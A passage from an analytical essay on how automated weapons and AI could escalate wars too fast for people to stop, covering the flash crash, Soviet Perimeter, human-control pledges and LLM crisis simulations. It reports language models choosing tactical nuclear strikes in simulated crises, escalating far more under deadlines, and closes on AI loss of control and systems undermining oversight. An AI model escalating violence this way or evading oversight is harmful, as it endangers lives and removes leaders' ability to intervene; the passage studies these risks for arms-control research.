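Suppose also that people need five minutes to notice the fighting, understand it and stop it. The table shows how much the intensity has changed by then.

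| Value of k | One exchange a minute (5 in all) | One every five seconds (60 in all) | One a second (300 in all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | × 0.90 | × 0.30 | × 0.002 |
| 1.00 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 1.02 | × 1.10 | × 3.3 | × 380 |
| 1.05 | × 1.28 | × 19 | × 2.3 million |

With k at 1.02, one exchange a minute makes the fighting about 10 percent more intense by the time people step in, while one exchange a second makes it 380 times as intense. With k below 1, the fighting dies out at any speed, and sooner between fast machines. Speed therefore worsens escalation only when the forces' rules already produce it. Forces limited to one exchange a minute can also reach a 380-fold rise if their rules are violent enough to push k to about 3.3.

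k can exceed 1 without anyone choosing it, because it depends on what both sides do. If each side's software responds with 1 percent more fire than it received, k is 1.01 × 1.01, or about 1.02. Two forces that reply exactly in kind get the same result if each side's sensors overcount incoming shots by 1 percent. This makes testing difficult, because a military can measure its own contribution to k but has to guess the enemy's.

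One side can also bring k below 1 by itself. If one force returns 5 percent more fire than it receives and the other returns 10 percent less, k is 1.05 × 0.90, or 0.945, and the exchange fades. Until then, the restrained side takes more fire than it returns. A navy might accept that if it risked losing only a few drones, but would be unlikely to if it expected to lose the whole swarm.

The time people need to intervene matters as much as the pace of the machines. If they could stop the fighting after one minute instead of five, the 380-fold rise would shrink to 3.3-fold. But people can also take much longer. Altmann and Sauer recall that in April 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million, a price no buyer paid. A price that starts at $100 and rises by a third each round would reach that level in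 about 43 rounds, or six weeks at one round a day. Either seller could have stopped the increases at any time, but the price climbed for weeks before one of them did.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Programs in financial markets react to each other much faster than those two sellers' programs did. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices were already down more than 4 percent when they fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission jointly investigated this "flash crash" and published their findings that September.

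Regulators traced the crash to an investor who wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on an index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used a program that sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought contracts and resold them to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings.

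The fast traders were mostly passing the same contracts among themselves, but each trade added to the volume that set the selling program's pace. Under the 9 percent rule, those 14 seconds of trading would have added about 2,400 contracts to the next minute's sales, which would have given the fast traders more contracts to pass around. The rule was harmless in a market full of ordinary buyers but led to escalation when the buyers were mostly other programs.

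CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, disputed the weight that the inquiry gave to one seller, noting that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the program was selling. But volume counts a contract again each time it changes hands, so it is a poor measure of how much one seller matters. According to FOW, investors trading for longer-term reasons sold a net 80,000 contracts and bought 50,000 between 2:32 and 2:45. The program sold 35,000 contracts in that period, more than the 30,000 difference between those sales and purchases.

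At 2:45:28, the exchange's software automatically stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. The journalist Drum (2010) relates that prices stabilised when trading resumed and then recovered, although the investor's program went on selling until 2:51. The pause was too short for anyone to study the market, but it gave selling pressure time to ease and buyers time to come forward, which brought k below 1.

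Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had a different kind of accident on 1 August 2012. The SEC (2013) found that the firm had incorrectly installed new code in the system that sent its orders to the market. The mistake triggered an old, defective function, and the system stopped registering when it had filled an order. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

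One faulty program caused Knight's loss, rather than two programs provoking each other, so the case is more useful as a check on the model's five-minute allowance for people to intervene. Knight's staff wanted to stop the losses, faced no enemy and had working communications, yet the faulty orders continued for 45 minutes. A headquarters under electronic attack may well need more than five minutes to intervene.

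The analogy with markets fails because no authority can halt both forces. CME's software halted all buyers and sellers at once, so none of them had to trust the others to stop. After the crash, regulators added a rule that halts trading in a single stock for five minutes if its price moves 10 percent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Altmann and Sauer note that such mechanisms depend on an authority that can enforce shared rules, which international politics lacks. The Autonomous Incidents Agreement that Horowitz suggests, modelled on a Cold War agreement about incidents at sea, would only give states a forum for sharing information.

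A state can program its own weapons to pause, but a one-sided pause may worsen the escalation. Burgess Laird, in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), warns that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat a lull in the enemy's operations as an opening and attack harder. Low prices attract buyers, which slows a market's fall, but a weakened enemy may attract further attacks. A destroyed force also cannot recover within minutes the way the share indices did.

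### A wargame and simulated crises

The experiments on automated escalation use simulations. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame in which players commanded forces with AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. A player who signals resolve by giving machines more autonomy also leaves people less time to intervene when both sides are most nervous.

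Wong and colleagues call their study exploratory and recommend wargames with more scenarios. One game can show that players may escalate unintentionally under a particular set of rules, but not how often this would happen. Wong and colleagues also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Laird's warning about pauses is based on the same weakness.

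Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and diplomatic decisions for simulated nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, but most occasionally made a violent or nuclear move far outside their usual pattern.

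In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Neither model saw the other's choice before making its own. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

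At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. The models sometimes lowered the level of violence, but they never chose any of the eight available concessions.

Twelve of the games had a deadline, and GPT-5.2 escalated much further in those. In open-ended play, it lost all four games against other models, and its median peak of escalation was nuclear posturing. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one, and its median peak was between a strategic nuclear threat and a final nuclear warning. A military that had tested the model only in open-ended crises would have thought it was restrained.

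A deadline in these games was a final turn and did not limit thinking time. Together, the two models in a game produced about 2,400 words of reasoning per turn. GPT-5.2 was therefore in the position of a leader who will lose unless something changes by Friday, not a gun crew with four seconds left. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the scenarios' stories.

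The scoring gave the models another reason to escalate. In each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough gain won the game. A model that played to win had to escalate further than its opponent. The high rate of nuclear use therefore partly results from the rules, and 21 games are too few to estimate rates precisely.

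Payne's simulation also included accidents, which replaced a chosen action with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended, much as only the northern swarm's owners could have known that their drones had not fired. All-out nuclear war broke out in three cases, all with a deadline. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and an accident raised it to the top. Each nuclear action carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident. At 10 percent, the chance of at least one accident in ten such actions is 65 percent, so a faster exchange also allows more accidents before people can intervene.

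An earlier study by Payne, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), had a very different result. In three English-language scenarios about international politics, models could negotiate, match the opponent or escalate, and they escalated once in more than 700 decisions. They generally preferred to negotiate when they stood to gain and to match when they stood to lose. When two sides match each other, k is exactly 1, so even a slight overcount of the enemy's fire would make their exchange grow.

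*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to choose a response in 76 escalation scenarios. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. When the researchers put the same question to a model five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the questions. A model may therefore de-escalate one crisis and escalate another that looks the same. A military could not treat k as a fixed property of such a model, however carefully it tested the model.

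These model studies test dispositions, not reaction speed, so they help to estimate k in the escalation model but not how many exchanges would take place in five minutes. The software that steers a swarm may also have little in common with a language model that writes out its reasoning. Payne's games do not show that machines escalate more than people would, because no people played them. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did compare the two, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues summarise the result as showing that models can be more aggressive than national security experts, and that the models' answers shift when the scenario changes.

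### Distance, supplies and political leaders

Distance between the swarms gives people time to intervene only if the software waits for each attack to arrive before replying. If the swarms were 4 km apart and their drones had to ram each other at 40 metres per second, each attack would take 100 seconds and a full exchange 200. People would then have five minutes to interrupt the second exchange. At 100 metres, the same drones could complete an exchange every five seconds, and drones with guns could do so in less than one second. If the software replies as soon as it detects a launch, an exchange can take a few seconds at any range, although people might still recall or destroy some of the weapons in flight.

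The supply of drones also limits how intense the fighting can become. Suppose each side has 1,000 drones and loses one in the first exchange, and k is 1.02. At one exchange a second, both swarms would be gone after 154 exchanges, or about two and a half minutes, before anyone could step in. The fighting would by then be about 21 times as intense as at the start, so the 380-fold rise in the table could not happen. At one exchange a minute, each side would have lost about five drones by the time people stepped in.

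A stronger objection is that political leaders control the larger steps. The model covers only the shots fired in one fight between two swarms. Bombing the enemy's ports, invading an ally or using a nuclear weapon is a different kind of act, and a drone swarm can't do any of them unless a government has given machines that authority too. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. On this view, a so-called flash war would be a single battle, and governments would then decide whether to go to war.

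No flash war is on record, although navies have used automatic defences for decades. A Phalanx gun shoots at the incoming missile and not at the ship that launched it, so it gives the enemy's weapons nothing new to respond to, and k stays close to zero. A flash war needs two forces whose automatic replies are themselves attacks, and such forces have not fought each other at scale in any known war. We can therefore infer little about the risk from the lack of cases, and those who predict flash wars have no example to cite.

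Laird answers the point about political leaders by arguing that fast losses can force them to act. A state that fears losing at machine speed would probably escalate, he writes, possibly even to nuclear use, and would feel pressure to strike first while it still could. If machines set the pace of the fighting, governments would also have little time to exchange messages or look for a way out. Leaders would still make the larger decisions, but after a defeat that none of them had chosen to risk.

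The swarm example shows how hard such a decision could be. Five minutes after the glint, both governments learn that their swarms were destroyed two and a half minutes earlier. Each has evidence that the other fired first. The southern records show a rocket flame from the north, and the northern records show an unprovoked attack from the south. An investigation might find the glint within a few days, but commanders on both sides want to know now whether to expect a second attack.

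Laird is forecasting how leaders would behave, and his argument is not independent of RAND's wargame report, because he contributed to it. Leaders may also find it easier to accept the loss of machines than of people. The report offers some indirect support for this, since it concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. Much would depend on what the machines were protecting. A government that loses 1,000 drones over an empty stretch of sea can wait a day before it responds. If the drones were defending an aircraft carrier with 5,000 people on board, its admirals would within minutes want permission to attack.

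## Nuclear warning and launch decisions

A leader who learns that nuclear missiles are on the way may have only minutes to respond. Nuclear-armed states have faced this pressure since the start of the missile age, so a short decision window alone does not seem to force them to hand launch decisions to machines. As far as outsiders know, only the Soviet Union came close to doing so, and it wanted to give its leaders more time rather than to react faster.

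### Minutes for a decision

In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, put the flight time at about 30 minutes for a land-based ballistic missile and about 15 for a submarine-launched one. They also quote a RAND engineer who says a hypersonic cruise missile, which can fly at five times the speed of sound, may strike six minutes after launch.

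The estimate that a president may have "at most, six minutes" to decide does not specify which missile is incoming. If it is the submarine missile, everything else takes nine minutes, from detecting and assessing the launch to sending the order and getting the American missiles out of their silos. The table deducts the same nine minutes from each flight time.

| Weapon | Flight time | Time left for the leader |
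|---|---|---|
| Land-based ballistic missile | About 30 minutes | About 21 minutes |
| Submarine-launched ballistic missile | About 15 minutes | About 6 minutes |
| Hypersonic cruise missile | About 6 minutes | None |

These figures are rough, and the flight times come from advocates of automation, who have a reason to stress how short they are. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) finds that in practically every nuclear-armed state, a single head of state has the authority to order a nuclear strike, so one person would have to use those minutes well.

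The deadline applies only if the leader intends to launch before the enemy's warheads land. This policy, called launch on warning, is meant to use missiles and bombers before an attack destroys them. A state can instead absorb the attack and retaliate with whatever weapons survive. Its leaders then have hours or days to decide, but the country suffers terrible damage first. A ship's crew doesn't have this option, because it has to shoot down a missile before it hits. The shortest nuclear decision times therefore depend on both missile speed and doctrine, which a government can change.

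### False alarms and Stanislav Petrov

Leaders who launch on warning have to trust that the warning is correct. In an essay in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019), the disarmament researcher John Borrie describes an American false alarm from November 1979. Somebody mistakenly loaded an exercise tape onto a computer at the North American air defence command, and the warning system displayed an incoming attack. Operators discovered the error by checking their radars, which did not share the computer's data.

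On 3 June 1980, at 2:26 in the morning, officers telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 220 Soviet missiles. They called back minutes later to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was preparing to tell Carter when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. Technicians traced the error to a failed computer chip that cost less than a dollar.

In the best-known case, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the command centre for Oko, a Soviet satellite system designed to detect the hot exhaust of missiles. At about half past midnight on 26 September 1983, his display showed five missiles coming from the United States. Petrov and his team checked other information but could not establish that the alarm was false. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, since the Soviet reply would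 be massive, and he reported the alarm as false. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds, which the system registered as missile exhaust.

Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. Petr Topychkanov, who wrote the chapter on Russia in Boulanin's collection, gives him a smaller role. Petrov had to interpret the display and report to his commanders, and other officials would have decided whether to launch. Oko was also one of several sources of warning, and none of the others supported the alert. By reporting a false alarm, Petrov removed one serious risk, but nobody can know what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

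His reasoning is also hard to reproduce in software. The satellite data contained nothing to contradict the alarm, so he relied on his understanding of what an American first strike would look like. That reasoning would make a poor fixed rule, because an attacker who knew of it could have opened with five missiles.

Better software would reduce the number of false alarms, but real attacks are so rare that most alarms might still be false. Suppose that a warning system produces a serious false alarm every five years and that a real attack comes once in 500 years. There would be 100 false alarms for each real one, or ten if an algorithm eliminated 90 percent of them. A machine that launched on every alarm would then have about ten chances in eleven of starting a war by mistake before any real attack came. An alarm is more likely to be real during a severe crisis, but that is also when an adversary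 is most likely to believe that a mistaken launch was deliberate.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

Until the end of the Cold War, Soviet plans relied on launch on warning because the leadership doubted that its weapons would survive an American first strike. It also feared that the strike would kill the people who could order retaliation. In 1974 the government decided to develop Perimeter, a command system for that situation, which became operational in 1985.

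Topychkanov describes it as a series of requests for a yes or no:

1. A person puts the system on alert, or sensors do so after registering a nuclear attack.
2. The system sends a request to the General Staff, which passes it to the supreme commander if he is alive and reachable.
3. If nobody answers, the request goes to the "nuclear briefcase" that links the leadership to the missile forces.
4. If there is still no answer, it goes to the command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces.
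5. Only if all of them are silent does the system start the retaliation.

Borrie's account has fewer steps and gives people more to do. Soviet leaders would first issue a preliminary command. Sensors would then look for the shaking, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions, and the system would check whether its links to the leadership still worked. If those links had failed, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to silos, submarines and bombers.

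The accounts differ on whether a person always had to take the last step. In Borrie's account, the duty officers take it. Topychkanov writes that authorised people could cancel the process at any stage, but that the design also allowed fully automated operation. Historians also dispute whether the Soviet Union completed the system. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a reference work edited by Pavel Podvig, says that only the command rockets ever operated, while Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the rocket forces, said in 2009 that the whole system worked and that Russia kept upgrading it. The name is also in doubt. Borrie uses "Dead Hand" for the wider retaliation system and "Perimeter" for its rockets, but Topychkanov has found no support for the name "Dead Hand" in open Russian sources.

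On either account, Perimeter would act only after nuclear explosions had occurred and the leaders had failed to respond, so it was not meant to act faster than people could. The Soviet Union apparently believed that the system made a crisis safer, because a leader who was sure of retaliation could switch it on and wait instead of launching on a warning that might be false. In that case, delegation would have given leaders more time to decide.

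Perimeter's benefit came with a risk of accident. Topychkanov finds it hard to imagine the system going on alert without a nuclear attack, because the sensors had to confirm one. But the officers in the bunker would have had little reason or time to question its warnings. The journalist David Hoffman, whom Borrie quotes, suggests that men who had repeatedly drilled the same checklist would simply have followed it. The United States had similar communication rockets but never linked them to automatic triggers, for fear of an accident. Moscow also kept Perimeter secret from Washington, so it could not deter an American strike on the Soviet leadership.

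Russia froze Perimeter in 1995. In 2011 the commander of the rocket forces said it was operational again, and no official has explained why it was reactivated. Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of those forces, confirmed in 2018 that it worked. But he warned that it would lose its purpose if American intermediate-range missiles returned to Europe, because a first strike might then leave Russia too few weapons to carry out Perimeter's orders. The Soviet Union had about 39,000 warheads when Perimeter entered service, and Russia had about 6,850 in 2018.

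### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

Lowther and McGiffin argue that the United States may need an automated system of its own. In their view, stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons could soon leave a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. They consider three other ways out:

- **A stronger second strike.** The United States could put its land-based missiles on trucks and trains, so that more would survive. It would still have to accept the deaths of many Americans, and perhaps of its leaders, before it responded.
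- **Pre-emption.** With better intelligence, the president could strike when an enemy was preparing to attack. Lowther and McGiffin call this antithetical to American values but possibly better than the destruction of the country.
- **Equal danger.** American missiles close to a rival's borders would shorten the rival's decision window too, and might frighten it into arms control. If one nuclear power refused to take part, a race for first-strike weapons would follow.

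Under their fourth option, a president would approve responses to various attacks in advance. An AI system would detect an attack, choose the approved response that fitted it, and direct that response. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported the idea critically, and Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed it up as giving AI control over the launch button. The machine, rather than a person such as Petrov, would judge whether an attack was real. It would also act on warning, whereas Perimeter waited for explosions.

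Lowther and McGiffin are less committed to this option than their title implies. They say their main concern is to get the problem of shrinking decision time recognised, and that AI has numerous failures. They also admit that a machine can learn Go by playing it many times but has no way to practise nuclear war. Five years later they returned to the subject in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, citing China's nuclear expansion, Russia's threats over Ukraine and North Korea's growing arsenal. Those developments may make an attack more likely or larger, but they do not shorten a missile's flight time.

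In his reply, *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) argues that the new weapons have changed little. A hypersonic glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but it is slower over a long route, so the president would have more time. Russia's Poseidon torpedo could destroy a port but could not reach Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the headquarters of US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. O'Brien believes that Russia built the new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences. He does not address hypersonic cruise missiles, which have the shortest flight time of the weapons under debate, though Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that these were still in development.

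O'Brien also doubts that the machine would have an accurate picture of events. Go players can see every stone on the board, but in a crisis an enemy would feed false information to American sensors, and in a war it would attack the sensors and the networks that carry their data. He sees no sign that a computer would handle this better than people, who would also struggle.

He would rather protect the leadership's ability to give orders, with mobile command posts, spare communications, and sealed instructions on submarines for use if the government is destroyed. Refuelling the president's aircraft in mid-air would keep the president fairly safe for hours longer. These measures would relieve the time pressure more than automation would, because a surprise attack could destroy bombers and silos within minutes but not the missile submarines that the United States always keeps at sea. The country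 would still need somebody alive with the authority to give those submarines orders, and it can arrange that without letting software decide whether an attack is real.

### Why a secure second strike reduces the need for automation

Horowitz predicts that the more confidence a state has in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways in its nuclear forces. If its weapons will survive an attack, it gains little from responding a few minutes sooner, and a mistake could be catastrophic. A state that expects to lose its weapons, however, may accept an unreliable machine because it considers waiting riskier.

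Suppose two states each expect a fifth of their warheads to survive a first strike, and the attacker's missile defences can stop ten warheads. A state with 1,000 warheads would have 200 left, and 190 would get through, so it can wait for proof that the attack is real. A state with 50 warheads would have ten left, and none would get through. It must launch on warning, hide more of its weapons, or accept that it cannot retaliate.

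Horowitz expects vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, to be most tempted to automate nuclear decisions. Russia may be tempted too, since it considers its conventional forces weaker than America's and might turn to nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Autocratic leaders have another motive, because automation leaves fewer people who could refuse a launch order. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

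The danger also depends on which of Horowitz's three stages of trust a military has reached. Officers who trust a new warning algorithm too much may accept a false alarm that Petrov would have questioned. Officers who have become too sceptical after disappointments may ignore an algorithm that correctly identifies an alarm as false. Experience should correct both mistakes, but officers gain it slowly without real attacks to learn from, and a vulnerable state may feel unable to wait.

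Horowitz concedes that the evidence does not yet support even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. Militaries have only begun to adopt AI, and they keep their nuclear systems secret. The Soviet case fits his thesis because a state that feared a disarming strike built the most automated command system known. It also shows that a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate depends on more than the size of its arsenal, because the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads and still feared that nobody would be left to order their use.

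The United States fits the thesis less well. Horowitz suggests that confidence in its second strike may explain why senior officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. Yet it still keeps part of its force ready to launch on warning, as Borrie notes, although its submarines would allow it to wait. Evidently, habit, war plans and the wish to save land-based missiles can keep a state ready to launch early even when it has a secure second strike. To test the thesis properly, researchers would need to measure each state's confidence independently of how it behaves.

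AI could also weaken a state's confidence that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. Drones and algorithms might track mobile launchers, and sensors at narrow passages might detect submarines heading for the open sea. Horowitz doubts that this would make a first strike reliable, since a launcher can move before a missile arrives, and small underwater drones have limited power and poor communications. But Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a state may become distrustful merely because it believes its forces are exposed. By improving its surveillance, a government could therefore push a rival toward automating launch decisions, even while refusing to automate its own.

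### Whether faster warning gives leaders time

Horowitz also sets out a case for using AI in nuclear warning. If an algorithm recognises a launch sooner, the leader has more time to think and is less likely to order a hasty strike in response to a false alarm.

If detection and assessment take four of the nine minutes in the earlier time budget, and AI halves them, the leader would have eight minutes to decide instead of six when the missile comes from a submarine, a third more. The time would grow from 21 minutes to 23 for a land-based missile, but the leader would still have no time to decide if a cruise missile arrived in six minutes.

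An extra two minutes could be valuable. In 1980, Brzezinski learned that the alarm was false only a short time after the call reporting 2,200 missiles. But an algorithm cannot make a missile visible to radar any sooner, so the independent check that exposed the 1979 error might take as long as before.

A rival can also remove the added time by moving its submarines closer. If this cuts the flight from 15 minutes to 13, the leader has six minutes again. A rival would have a motive to do this if it saw faster American warning as preparation for a faster American launch. Lowther and McGiffin's option of equal danger would deliberately shorten an opponent's decision time in the same way.

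More false alarms could also use up the time gained by earlier warning. An algorithm that reports earlier has less evidence, and unless it is also more accurate, it will raise more alarms for people to investigate. Engineers would have to train it largely on simulated attacks, and it could fail on an unusual event that nobody had thought to simulate, such as the reflections that caused Oko's false alarm. A military that trusted the algorithm might also cut watch officers, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that those who remained might defer to it.

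Finally, the armed forces may not give the leader the minutes saved. They could instead use the time to add options to the briefing, or launch earlier so that more missiles escape destruction. The present procedure already wastes time. Arms Control Today's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* reports that in exercises and real missile alerts over about a decade, the call to an emergency conference often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. Two more minutes might allow an adviser to join, but a better way of contacting advisers might do the same.

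Faster warning therefore helps if the government reserves the extra minutes for checking and consultation, and if rivals do not respond by shortening their missiles' flight times. Neither condition depends on the warning algorithm. Deciding to wait out an attack would gain far more time, but this is viable only for a state with a secure second-strike capability.

### Pressure from a fast conventional war

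AI in conventional forces could increase the pressure on a state's nuclear decisions even if the state keeps AI out of its nuclear forces. Horowitz argues that if automated forces can win a conventional war very quickly, a government may fear losing its command centres before it can consider using nuclear weapons. It could respond by adopting launch on warning, or by pre-delegating nuclear authority to commanders in the field, as the United States did during the Cold War before it narrowed the practice.

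The pressure is worse where nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. If drones destroy the radars and communications around a missile base in the first hour of a war, the attacker may only want to clear a path for its aircraft. But the defender loses protection for its nuclear weapons and cannot tell whether the missiles are next. Johnson argues that such attacks could put a weaker nuclear state in a "use-them-or-lose-them" position. In his view, AI strengthens an existing trend toward faster wars and mixed forces, but does not create the danger.

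Horowitz gives reasons for doubt. States already plan for conventional defeat, and their nuclear plans assume decisions made under stress with little time. A quick battlefield defeat need not threaten submarines at sea, so nuclear deterrence could survive it. He accepts that command systems shared by conventional and nuclear forces complicate this, since a conventional attack on them could also disable nuclear forces.

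In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) warns that AI-enabled weapons could strike nuclear-related sites and provoke nuclear retaliation. He says that India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan, but gives no details. If he is right, the case illustrates the danger, but Pakistan's response also shows that a state can suffer such a strike without using nuclear weapons.

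If automation in conventional forces makes a government fear a fast war, it may authorize officers in advance to use nuclear weapons. This does not require the government to trust machines, since a person still makes every launch decision. But the leader loses direct control of nuclear use, and the officers may have minutes to act and know little about what is happening elsewhere.

### What states have promised and what others can check

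*“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, an Arms Control Association page reviewed in July 2026, lists commitments to human control from every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine. The commitments do not all cover the same part of the process.

| Source of the commitment | What people are to control |
|---|---|
| Britain's defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Political control of British nuclear weapons "at all times" |
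| American, British and French working paper, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Joint statement by Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 | The execution of the president's decisions, through "positive human actions" |
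| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | All relevant weapons systems, with people ultimately responsible |
| India's statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Russia's report to the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear weapons generally, with human judgment playing "a decisive role" |

Pakistan has also said it supports meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, the Trump administration renewed the American promise of human control, which again covered the information that reaches the president.

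Software can shape a decision without making it. Under the wording Biden and Xi agreed, an algorithm could judge whether an attack was under way and draw up the list of responses, as long as a leader chose one. The posture review requires a person in those earlier steps too. It seems to rule out an American "dead hand" (an automated retaliation system), whereas a president who had approved the responses in advance might claim to have complied with the Biden–Xi wording. Under any of these texts, the required person could still be an officer who forwards whatever the screen shows.

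States have been less willing to agree to a common demand. On 6 November 2025, a United Nations committee approved a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, according to the United Nations. China must have abstained, since RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either abstained or voted against.

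These votes do not prove that the governments opposed plan to automate nuclear launches. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) begins by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. A government that intends to keep its arsenal might reject the text for that reason alone.

Outsiders can check the wording of a promise, whether an American law passed and the result of a vote, but not how a warning centre uses its software or whether a crew would wait for a person to decide in a war. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about national positions or the meaning of terms such as "human control". As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce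 the principle. Kimball proposes regular reports by military officials and independent audits, but no state has to accept either.

Inspectors could in theory examine a command system, but they would also learn where it was weak. That would be most dangerous for the states with the least secure forces, which Horowitz also expects to be the least willing to promise human control. Without such access, outsiders may learn little. Specialists still disagree about whether Perimeter could launch without a person, more than forty years after it entered service.

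## Whether loss of control is chosen or an alignment failure

Leaders can lose control of a war fought at machine speed because they chose to give up oversight for speed, or because their AI systems behaved in ways nobody intended. These causes call for different remedies, but many real cases involve both.

### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment written for governments, defines loss of control as a situation in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Its chapter on the subject covers only "active" loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight. A footnote excludes "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that they no longer control the outcome.

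The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes the passive kind more fully, as people delegating important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) names competitive pressure and strong trust in AI as the reasons people delegate. Together these descriptions come close to the argument from speed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control to include both kinds.

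*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway. Anyone in control must be able to change goals, observe events and act on them, deal with disturbances, and keep subordinates working toward the same ends. In one of the paper's examples, a delivery company does not steer its trucks but is in control as long as the parcels arrive and it can give the drivers new orders.

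On this view, delegation is not in itself a loss of control. Suppose a government that wants to stay out of a war lets a drone swarm defend a strait without approval for each shot. The government is in control if the swarm stops every raid and its orders can be changed each morning. But if the swarm follows the same orders, a rival's swarm reacts and a war begins, the government has lost control over whether it stays out of a war. The 2026 Safety Report's chapter covers neither outcome, because the swarm did not undermine oversight in either case. The swarm's software may also be too specialised to count as general-purpose AI.

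*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) collects definitions from several organisations and finds no consensus. Some define loss of control as AI operating beyond oversight. Under such a definition, the government might have lost control in both outcomes as soon as it stopped approving shots.

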